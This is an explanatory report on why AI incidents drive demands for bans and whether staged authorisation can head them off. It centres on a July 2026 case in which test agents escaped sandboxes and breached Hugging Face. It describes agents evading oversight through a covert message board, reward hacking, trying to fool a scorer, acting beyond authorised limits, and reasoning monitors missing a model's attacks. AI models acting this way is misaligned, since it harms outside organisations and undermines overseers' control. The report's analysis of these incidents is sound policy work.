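# Pressure to ban advanced AI after harmful incidents, and whether controlled deployment can prevent it

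## How harmful incidents turn into demands for a ban

When a powerful technology causes harm, some people conclude that the technology itself should be stopped. Demands to ban nuclear power grew after reactor accidents. Recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and driverless taxis all faced similar demands, with very different results. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest case, especially since July 2026, when AI agents belonging to the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as code and web access to carry out many steps towards a goal.

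A common proposal for preventing a ban is to release a technology in stages, with an authority reviewing the results of each stage before permitting the next. Whether this works depends as much on politics as on engineering, particularly on how accidents lead to demands for a law.

### What people mean by a ban

The word "ban" can mean a prohibition, a moratorium or a suspension. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing or using a technology, with no fixed end, such as many countries' bans on using asbestos in buildings. A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. For example, a town council might stop granting permits for new wells until it has a survey of the groundwater. In a suspension, the authority withdraws permission from one product, firm or site while the others carry on, as when a health inspector shuts one restaurant.

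Graduated authorisation starts before anything has gone wrong. A learner drives with an instructor, then takes a test, then in some countries drives under restrictions for a year or two, and a court can take the licence away at any point. This is one form of controlled-deployment regime, a set of rules under which only permitted people use a technology, in permitted settings, with monitoring and a way to stop it. Graduated authorisation also requires evidence from each step before allowing wider use.

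In practice the categories overlap. A moratorium "until the technology is safe" amounts to a prohibition if nobody can say what would count as safe, and suspending the only firm in a market stops the whole technology. Public support for them overlaps too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey that asked Americans separately about slowing AI down and about banning its most advanced forms. People who favoured one tended to favour the other, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the two answers always moved together.

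A backlash is a rise in demands to restrict a whole technology rather than correct one product or firm. Most accidents do not cause a backlash.

### Capability and control

Uncontrolled execution occurs when a system acts on the real world in a way that no responsible person authorised or could stop in time. A robot lawnmower that rolls into a neighbour's garden and shreds the tulips is a small example. Such an incident leads to an apology and perhaps a refund, because the worst the mower can do next is damage more plants.

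A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, might look for security holes in a bank's software while the bank's engineers watch. The model could do serious damage, and some people will dislike the idea, but someone is in charge of it and can switch it off.

A system's capability determines the most harm it could do, and control is the reason to believe the actual harm will be much smaller. An incident that reveals both high capability and a lack of control alarms people, even if it did little damage, because it changes how much harm they expect from the next one. The table gives the expected response in each situation.

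| | Controlled execution | Uncontrolled execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Ordinary complaints, which existing product rules can handle | Anger at one product or firm; calls for a recall, compensation or a suspension |
| **High capability** | Unease; calls for disclosure, licensing or slower release, without much urgency | Backlash; calls for a moratorium or a prohibition on the whole technology |

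These are expectations, and history may not bear them out. Misuse is one case that fits them poorly. If a hostile state used AI agents to shut down another country's power grid, the victims would have seen highly capable AI that they could not stop, yet much of their anger would go to the hostile state, and many would want more AI for their own defence. People also argue after an incident about whether the AI was under control, with the firm usually insisting that it could have intervened and its critics pointing out that it didn't.

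An event in the bottom-right cell can be a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger credible.

### From an accident to a law

Political scientists have studied such events for decades as "focusing events." Thomas Birkland uses the term for events that are sudden and fairly rare, that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The last condition is important because it gives officials no head start in preparing an account of what happened.

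Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They can also mobilize interest groups, which then fight over how broadly to define the issue. After a leak at a chemical plant, residents may want to discuss the whole chemical industry, while the company wants to discuss only the valve that leaked. That fight often determines whether the response is a suspension or a prohibition. If the groups seeking a broader definition win, the remedy applies to the technology rather than to one site or firm.

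An event alone rarely leads to a law, and the standard account of what else is needed is the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 model, which Signé (2026) reviews for the Brookings Institution in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. Kingdon described three streams that run through politics more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the solution stream, which Kingdon called the policy stream, experts and officials develop proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally the three streams meet and a policy window opens for a short time. Someone still has to push a proposal through it, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

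An accident gives legislators a problem to solve and may shift the politics, but it doesn't give them a solution. Under pressure, they will choose from proposals that already exist. A licensing scheme needs an agency, technical standards and a budget, whereas a ban can fit on a page. If nobody has prepared a more detailed policy such as licensing in advance, a ban has an advantage that has little to do with its merits.

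Birkland found that focusing events do not open policy windows automatically, so the process is less mechanical than it sounds in Kingdon's model. Much depends on whether people already cared about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Birkland (2018) later judged Kingdon's original notion of a focusing event too broad, and urged caution about the appealing idea that a disaster makes the real problem clear and so speeds up the right policy.

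Many demands also reach the agenda but go no further. Later versions of the model, which Signé surveys, separate an agenda window, when a problem and a proposal come together, from a decision window, when the proposal must survive vetoes, party vote counts and bargaining. By one account, the first window produces only a commitment to do something, and different people then decide what to do. A bill to ban a technology, or a minister's promise to ban it, is therefore weak evidence that a ban is coming. For AI, the subject of public concern also matters. Signé cites work by Schiff, who found that public attention on social media influenced the US Congress when it focused on AI's economic effects, but not when it focused on ethics.

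### Why death tolls are a poor guide

Cars kill far more people than nuclear reactors do, but they don't face correspondingly more demands for regulation. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained why in *Perception of risk* (1987), a review of years of questionnaire studies. Researchers had asked people to rate many hazards for overall risk and for qualities such as newness, controllability and the potential for catastrophe. The qualities fell into two clusters. The first, dread, covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and put risks on people who may not benefit. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that people cannot observe, that are new, or whose harm shows up late.

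Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths fairly closely, while lay people's followed dread. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly lay people wanted government to regulate it. In one comparison of thirty activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest, but experts ranked it twentieth.

Unfamiliarity also adds to this. A train crash can kill dozens of people and change very little, because everybody understands trains. A minor accident in a system that few people understand can look like the first sign of something much worse, and Slovic argued that the public reacts to that possibility. A warning shot works in the same way. An AI agent that acts outside anyone's control ought to score high on both clusters, regardless of how much damage it does.

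Recent surveys on AI fit the pattern. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, so that the researchers could measure the effect of each feature separately. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap between public and private oversight. In China the difference pointed the same way but was too small to rule out chance. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, and it did not vary with left-right ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear energy,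 where opinion on regulation has shifted with perceived risk and prominent events.

Wanting safety first is not the same as wanting a ban, and every option in that experiment was a form of regulation. The survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI, and for a global ban on developing sentient AI. Average support for the bans was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Perceived risk predicted that support better than anything else in the analysis, including trust, age, politics and income. A person one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) higher in perceived risk was, on average, 0.59 standard deviations higher in support for bans and 0.49 higher in support for slowing AI down. A single survey cannot establish that alarm causes the support, since some people may simply dislike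 AI and answer every question accordingly. Still, this one gives no sign that alarmed people support only a slowdown and not a ban.

### When a shock leads to an international agreement

National governments can ban a technology on their own, but when it moves across borders as easily as software, opponents can object that other countries will carry on with it. Agreement between states therefore matters. A comparison of nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and recent pandemics suggests that a shock is more likely to produce such agreement when existing institutions can convene the parties, the cause is clearly identified, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and solutions are ready to use.

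Chernobyl met the conditions and led to two binding conventions within five months, while Three Mile Island, whose harm stayed inside the United States, led to none. The response to ozone depletion shows the role of preparation most clearly. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, and for ten years industry lobbied successfully against controls. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme already had a negotiating framework, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell, which led it to support regulation it had opposed. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

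COVID-19 was a far greater shock but produced a weaker result. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm was worldwide, but governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. The resulting pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, gives nobody direct power to enforce it, and does not include the United States.

This comparison is rough and cannot predict much. The cases are not a random sample, because they are well documented and already figure in debates about AI. The five conditions overlap and depend on accidents of politics. The comparison also counts any kind of agreement as an outcome, which limits what it can show about bans. The Chernobyl conventions oblige states to notify and help one another after an accident, but they prohibit nothing. Only the ozone treaty phased out a technology, and replacements were available.

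AI falls short on several of the conditions. If AI trading systems crash a market, investigators may struggle to tell whether the model, the firm that deployed it or an attacker was at fault. AI also has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the reactor experts and treaty lawyers to act quickly in 1986. An AI disaster might therefore lead more readily to a patchwork of national bans and suspensions than to a common rule.

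### Whether it takes a disaster

Some people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly all mental work, expect a warning shot to persuade others of the danger. Others with the same fear think this is a serious mistake. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that alarming behaviour tends to appear first in its least alarming form. For example, a model tries to escape from its server, but only occasionally, and only in a contrived laboratory test. By the time a model does it competently, the behaviour is no longer news. The supplement also argues that any disaster humanity survives will probably come from a fairly weak system, so people may not connect it with superintelligence. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI's help, AI companies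 could answer that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics.

Some campaigners for a pause add that the facts will be muddled. If an AI system running intensive-care machines killed patients in several hospitals, the first reports would attribute the deaths to a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another. Much of the public would lose interest before investigators found the cause. These campaigners think an event serves as a warning only to people who already have an idea of the danger it illustrates and know what they would do next.

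The same argument should also worry anyone who hopes to avoid a ban, because prepared politicians could use even a minor AI accident to prohibit superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* points to the American invasion of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with the September 11 attacks. Officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks as an opportunity to do so. In that case, the severity of the response to an AI accident would depend less on the accident than on whether politicians were already prepared to seek a ban.

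According to a reply from August 2026, political will can form without a disaster, because understanding the danger can be enough. Concern about AI has grown for years without a catastrophe, and especially fast in 2026. Job losses alone could create the political will. The main argument is that comparisons with reactor accidents and oil spills are misleading. Politicians could wait for those to happen because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI failure might kill everyone, including them. According to this argument, once politicians understand that, they will treat AI as they would a possible war, much as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

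That last comparison does not help the argument much, because understanding a danger can lead governments to race for a technology as easily as to ban it. Governments understood in advance what an atomic bomb would do, and they responded by building one. Both superpowers later said they wanted complete disarmament but never agreed on the terms.

On public opinion, though, the reply looks right. Americans already leaned towards banning the most advanced AI in 2023, and the seven-country experiment found a preference for safety seven months before the breach at Hugging Face. Polls can show such opinion for years while legislators attend to other things, and an incident gives them a reason to act immediately. It seems that people can want a ban without a disaster, and that some event, perhaps a fairly harmless one, usually determines when they press for it.

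### The claim to be tested

Supporters of graduated authorisation argue that it makes a ban less likely. It could do so by reducing the number of incidents, by providing a remedy short of a ban when one occurs, or by increasing trust. A scheme might have any one of these effects without the others. Because the claim is only about how likely a ban is, someone who thinks a technology should be banned could accept all three effects and see them as reasons to oppose the scheme.

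Stepwise permits should reduce incidents because faults show up while few people are exposed, and the authority can require repairs before it allows wider use. Evidence that serious incidents are as frequent under these permits as where firms release at will would count against this. The comparison should use incidents per mile driven or per task completed, because a scheme that limits use will have fewer accidents for that reason alone. Harm that the permits don't cover would also count against it. Such harm may come from people who never applied for a permit, or from internal use, which is a developer's own running of a model, including in training and tests, before or without release.

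Small trials also cannot rule out rare failures. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of three per thousand, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The early steps of a deployment catch common faults well but often miss the rare, severe ones that are most likely to set off a backlash.

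The smaller remedy matters because legislators choose from the options available to them. Where a permit exists, an official can respond to public demands for action by withdrawing it from one firm the same day. A case in which the authority promptly suspended the firm responsible and the legislature banned the technology anyway would count against this explanation. A suspension that never ended would be nearly as damaging. So would evidence that demands for a ban faded just as quickly in places with no permits to withdraw, because the remedy would then have made no difference. Requiring government approval at every step also carries a risk, since the government can then stop a whole technology by withholding approval, without passing a ban.

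Trust is the hardest of the three to assess because its effect depends on whom or what people trust. With perceived risk held constant, Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted AI technology more were less likely to support bans. Those who had more trust in government, on a measure that included its power to regulate AI, were more likely to support them. Trust in AI companies had no clear connection with support for bans. A regulator that earns trust by running a careful permit scheme might therefore make the public more willing to accept a ban. For controlled deployment to reduce pressure for a ban, it has to raise trust in the technology as people encounter it under supervision.

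Precautions might even frighten people, who may reason that nobody guards against something harmless. The closest experiments concern the electromagnetic fields of mobile phones and their masts. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* reported two experiments from 2005 in which precautionary measures meant to reassure the public seemed to raise its concern. But a 2020 review, summarised in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, found that precautionary advice had no significant effect on the perceived risk of such fields in general, a small effect for phones and masts in particular, and no consistent effect on trust. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) tested 2,169 people in Germany and Greece, and their results contradicted the expectation that simple precautionary advice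 raises perceived risk and lowers trust.

Precautions thus seem to cause modest alarm at worst. But these studies tested information about phones on people who had not experienced an accident. A proper test would compare opinion before and after an accident in two places, one where an authority had approved the technology step by step and one where no authority had. The trust effect fails if confidence in the technology drops as far with approval as without it. Confidence could drop even further with approval if people feel that the authority vouched for the technology that hurt them.

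## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

AI developers test how well their models can hack before releasing them, partly to decide which safeguards the models need. In July 2026 OpenAI was running one such test, ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into programs with security flaws and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) admitted that hundreds of agents got out of the sandboxes, organised themselves on a message board that nobody had given them, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

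### From a note to a break-in

The first signs came during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file that its sandbox didn't contain. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some were using the same service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time.

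The agents carried on for another month, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, closed the holes it knew about and let testing resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, which the on-call staff had identified eight days before the response began.

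By 8 July the agents had found new routes to the internet and set up a new message board. Hugging Face dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. On 9 July the agents took over a program run by a customer of another company, Modal, and later used it as a base. On 10 July they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left publicly exposed. From 11 to 13 July they were inside the systems that run Hugging Face's service.

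Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

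OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was about the agents breaking into a research cluster inside OpenAI. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible, a detail from its conference talk that the programmer Simon Willison highlighted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

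### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data, including a large file of security-test material from a user's account. They also used four accounts on four other online services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, some of which belonged to the company's security monitoring tool.

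The best figures for the number of agents come from an investigation by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

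The damage was small by comparison. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data or interrupt its products. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions against the company failed. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the company's technical account told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

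Even so, the incident combined high capability with a loss of control, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded for attempts that score well. A model may learn to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and received full credit. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to probe and get around the training environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach.

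The second cause was the agents' persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents rarely gave up on these, though some may have been impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, and the agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longest were more likely to end up on the board.

OpenAI also trains models to work in teams, using an official messaging tool. It believes the agents generalised from this and looked for ways to collaborate when they had no such tool. Once they were in contact, they began to adopt one another's goals. One agent noted that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation to continue. Others refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in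 its reasoning.

When OpenAI first admitted the breach, it said that the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

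This is the most independent evidence about motive, but the investigators relied on OpenAI for their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators also concentrated on 7 to 13 July and inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

### How much better control would have helped

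The agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested because they were capable enough to find security flaws unknown to the software's makers and combine them into a working attack. OpenAI repaired its systems on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had found another way out by 8 July. A weaker model would probably have stayed stuck on its impossible task.

Weak control explains why the incident went on for so long. Afterward, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its public products use. In some of these trials, the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to the original tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached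 Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight.

People could have stopped the agents without any new technology. One team had seen the warning signs in May, and the on-call staff could have ended the run on 27 June. The breach still counts as uncontrolled execution, because nobody at OpenAI authorised the attack on Hugging Face or knew about it in time to intervene. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasised that OpenAI remained unaware of the attack for about a week.

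Better control would therefore probably have prevented this breach, but it is less certain to prevent the next one. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's July repairs lasted only two days, which is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

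### Why a rule about public release would not have applied

The model that led the attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release, so a law requiring permission before public release would not have covered it. OpenAI did release the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, that month, but the public version had safeguards that the company had reduced or removed in the tests.

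The incident is a problem for graduated authorisation, whose early steps are supposed to be the safest. The early step here was a test inside one company, and it harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Permits could even add to the risk, because an authority needs evidence of what a model can do before allowing wider use. Developers produce that evidence through tests like ExploitGym, often with the safeguards off.

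Controls on released models also hindered Hugging Face's response. Its engineers tried to analyse the attack with commercial models from Anthropic, another leading AI developer, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

OpenAI's test had some features of controlled deployment. Few people could use the prototype, it was only permitted to run in the sandbox, there was some monitoring, and staff could end a run. But OpenAI set these conditions itself and decided on its own that testing could resume on 7 July. The breach is therefore good evidence against relying on release rules alone, but much weaker evidence against having an outside authority also set conditions for internal use, as some licensing proposals would require.

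### Other developers find similar cases

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models did not have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left it connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said that it was not connected. Claude attacked real systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most elaborate case, it published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

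These cases required much less capability than the attack on Hugging Face, and they were also rare. Anthropic found the three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, so a trial of a thousand runs would most likely have included none of them.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. It later withdrew that view. Its fuller assessment reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, and concluded that Anthropic's models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked,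 and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed. An authority deciding whether to suspend a developer in the first weeks after an incident might have to rely on an equally unreliable account.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also broken into another organisation's systems during testing. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), citing earlier reporting, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular was again the testing firm. According to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. The US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to question how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

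A government test also went wrong. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Moving risky tests from developers to a public authority would not by itself remove the danger.

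Google knew in July of three intrusions by its Gemini models but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. According to the newspaper's report, which Willison (2026) relayed, Google thought the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because the models had caused no harm and had stopped after identifying the systems as a real company's. The known number of such incidents therefore depends on which developers search their records and what they choose to publish. Without a duty to report, nobody can reliably compare how often incidents happen with and without permits.

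### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause was partly due to separate evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

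The main new safeguard is monitoring, which OpenAI now requires whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Automated monitors examine the agents' actions and available reasoning, using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitor. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not have been a sufficient reason under the new rule.

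OpenAI also promised stronger isolation for its sandboxes and clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run. It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

Almost all the evidence that OpenAI has put these measures in place comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues did not examine them. In the technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described several as unfinished, including a tool for quickly halting tests across the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release while it reviewed its safety practices, which gives some indirect support to its account.

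Even monitoring that works as designed might miss an attack. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents, those that reviewed the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. OpenAI's system checks actions as well as reasoning and may do better, but an outside test would be more convincing than OpenAI's own estimate.

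## The political response to the breach: kill switches, slowdowns and bills to ban superintelligence

Campaigners were calling for a halt to superintelligence well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After the breach, staff and heads of frontier AI companies began asking for ways to slow down, and legislators in Washington and London introduced bills within weeks. Some wanted a power to switch off a single dangerous model, some wanted the means to slow the whole industry later if necessary, and others wanted an immediate pause or a permanent ban.

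### Demands before July 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for more than a decade, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". That makes it a moratorium in the sense used here, although the statement didn't specify how to test whether either condition had been met.

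The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, reported more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Dastin's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* listed the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, media figures popular on the American right. The institute's early backers included Elon Musk, who now runs the AI developer xAI.

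In Britain, a non-profit called ControlAI was lobbying lawmakers one by one. California Insider reported that by December 2025 more than 100 supported its campaign, including a former minister for AI and a former defence secretary. That total included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The first American bill for a halt had aims beyond safety, and making AI safe would not have been enough to lift the halt. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, described this as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". But according to Gizmodo, the halt would last until Congress had also passed laws to protect jobs, keep data centres from raising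 electricity prices and share AI's profits with the public.

### A power to stop one model

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to let the federal government shut down an AI model. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Lieu's draft was ready before the public knew of the problem, which is how proposals get through a policy window in Kingdon's model.

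The bill would apply to companies that offer large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version, for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk.

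Once the Secretary determines that a serious incident has occurred, the government could order the company to take any of these actions, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if it heard nothing within five days, it could treat the request as refused and go to a federal appeals court.

Serious incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. None of these count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could have claimed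 the exemption. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a court might have sided with OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a prototype that the company never offered to anyone.

A clearer definition would still not have given the government time to act, because a shutdown order helps only when someone knows which model to shut down, and OpenAI learned that it was responsible only after the attack was over. The 15-day reporting rule might have helped more, because the government would have heard of such incidents soon after the companies did, unless the testing exemption covered them.

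DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raised two further doubts: the government would still depend on the company's cooperation, and a sufficiently capable model might get around the switch. An order to a company also cannot stop copies of a model that people have already downloaded, such as the Chinese model Hugging Face used to analyse the attack.

The bill's sponsors proposed a power of suspension but did not want to stop AI. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in a statement that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reproduced. Supporters of graduated authorisation hope that such a power will satisfy the public after an accident. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described a second House bill, from six members of both parties, that would require independent security audits of the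 most powerful models. Before OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that the National Security Agency test such models ahead of their release.

Two weeks later the bill had not passed, and Lieu was using the incidents other companies had disclosed to press for a vote. He told CNBC on 6 August that Congress needed to get it "across the finish line this year", in an interview summarised in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress's two-year term ends in early January 2027.

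### The means to slow down later

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter contains no commitments.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a quarter of those who signed by the end of the first day withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want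 a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained the AI companies' reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. All the companies would be safer if every one of them slowed down. But a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and influence to its rivals, and the danger would hardly shrink because the rivals would carry on. Each company therefore keeps going, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Promising to slow down doesn't solve this unless each company can check that the others are keeping the promise, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

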